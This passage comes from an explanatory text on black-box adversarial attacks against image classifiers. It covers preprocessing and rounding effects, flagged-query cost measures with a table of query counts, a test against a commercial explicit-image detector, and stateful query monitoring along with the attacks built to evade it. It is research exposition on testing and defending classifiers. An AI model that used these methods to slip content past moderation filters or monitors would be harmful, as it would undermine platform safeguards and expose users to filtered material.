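Multiplying the first row by the ratio of the side lengths (1,024/224, or 4.6) gives 21.0, 26.1 and 16.5. These are close to the measured distances, so wasted noise explains nearly the whole increase, and the noise is hardly more visible than before. For the Boundary Attack, the typical change is about 3 brightness levels per value in both the small and large images. The L2 distance exaggerates the protection because the larger image has about 21 times as many values.

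An attacker who knows the processing can do better by avoiding changes that the processing will remove. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that a few hundred queries can often identify common processing steps, and the attacker can reuse the result on every later image. Attacks that took the processing into account were about as effective as attacks on the model without it. Even the weakest of them beat the strongest attack that ignored the processing, so knowing the processing mattered more than using the latest search method. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion about resizing. Its label-only attack targets the resizing step and the classifier together, and most existing defenses for the resizing step were ineffective against it.

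Rounding creates another problem, because ordinary image files store only 256 levels per color value. HopSkipJump normally tests points very close to the decision boundary. On a challenge image at a distance of 1.6, each test would change a typical color value by about 0.0003 of a level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round away the change, so every test would return the same label. An attack that works in the laboratory can therefore fail on a real service until someone changes its settings.

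### When some queries cost more than others

The challenge counted every query equally. On a service that filters explicit images, an upload that passes costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter catches may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call the second kind flagged queries and propose measuring an attack by

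$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q$ is a number of queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured how well existing attacks performed on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original image's class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L∞ distance of 8/255.

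| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Attack | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries were flagged in every case, because the attacks locate the boundary by testing points on both sides of it, and inputs on one side are forbidden. A filter that suspends an account after ten violations would stop even RayS long before it finished.

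Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries and more harmless ones. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but takes many more drops than repeatedly halving the range, which breaks several. The redesigned RayS needed 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries to reach 8/255 and only 2.1 to 3.4 times more harmless ones.

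For L2 attacks, the version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flagged queries reduced them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased harmless queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. If one attack makes 2,000 queries, 1,000 of them flagged, and another makes 500,000, 600 of them flagged, the second costs the attacker less only if a flagged query costs more than about 1,250 times as much as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly put the threshold at roughly 1,000 times.

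The redesigned Opt-Attack beats the standard versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on the new measure, which counts only flagged queries, although it needs more queries in total.

The researchers also tested a commercial detector of explicit images on 200 photographs. Earlier tests of commercial systems had used three to five. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned this into a yes-or-no answer by counting 4 and 5 as flagged. RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median L∞ distance of 32/255, and the redesigned version needed 79. The changes to the images were noticeable, and four times the 8/255 that the same attack reached on laboratory models with 103 to 181 flagged queries. One of those models was a filter built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images.

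Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding to 256 levels probably explains why the commercial detector was harder to fool. The detector may also simply be more robust, which a test from outside can't rule out. The company sells the detector to other businesses, so it expects explicit images and doesn't penalize them. The experiment therefore counted the violations that a social network might punish, but nobody faced a real suspension.

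*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that these redesigned attacks overcorrect. Ordinary attacks give all queries equal weight, while the redesigned ones give harmless queries no weight, and some make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. The paper proposes attacks that can be adjusted to any relative weighting between these extremes. The right weighting depends on the service, and outsiders rarely know it.

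### Services that keep a record of queries

A service can also look for an attack in progress by checking for long series of nearly identical images, even if no single query breaks a rule. The challenge's rules excluded this defense.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of queries and searching it for sequences that seem intended to produce an adversarial example. It argues that a model with memory is more realistic in many settings than the stateless classifiers researchers usually test, and that memory gives the defender a much-needed advantage. The paper also introduces attacks designed to evade this monitoring, so keeping a history makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

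Such monitoring protects only against attacks developed by querying the service, and it leaves the model's decision boundary unchanged. An adversarial image made on a surrogate model may need just one query. The published version of Petuum-CMU's winning targeted attack from 2018 submitted only three finished images for each photograph, which would leave a monitor very little to detect.
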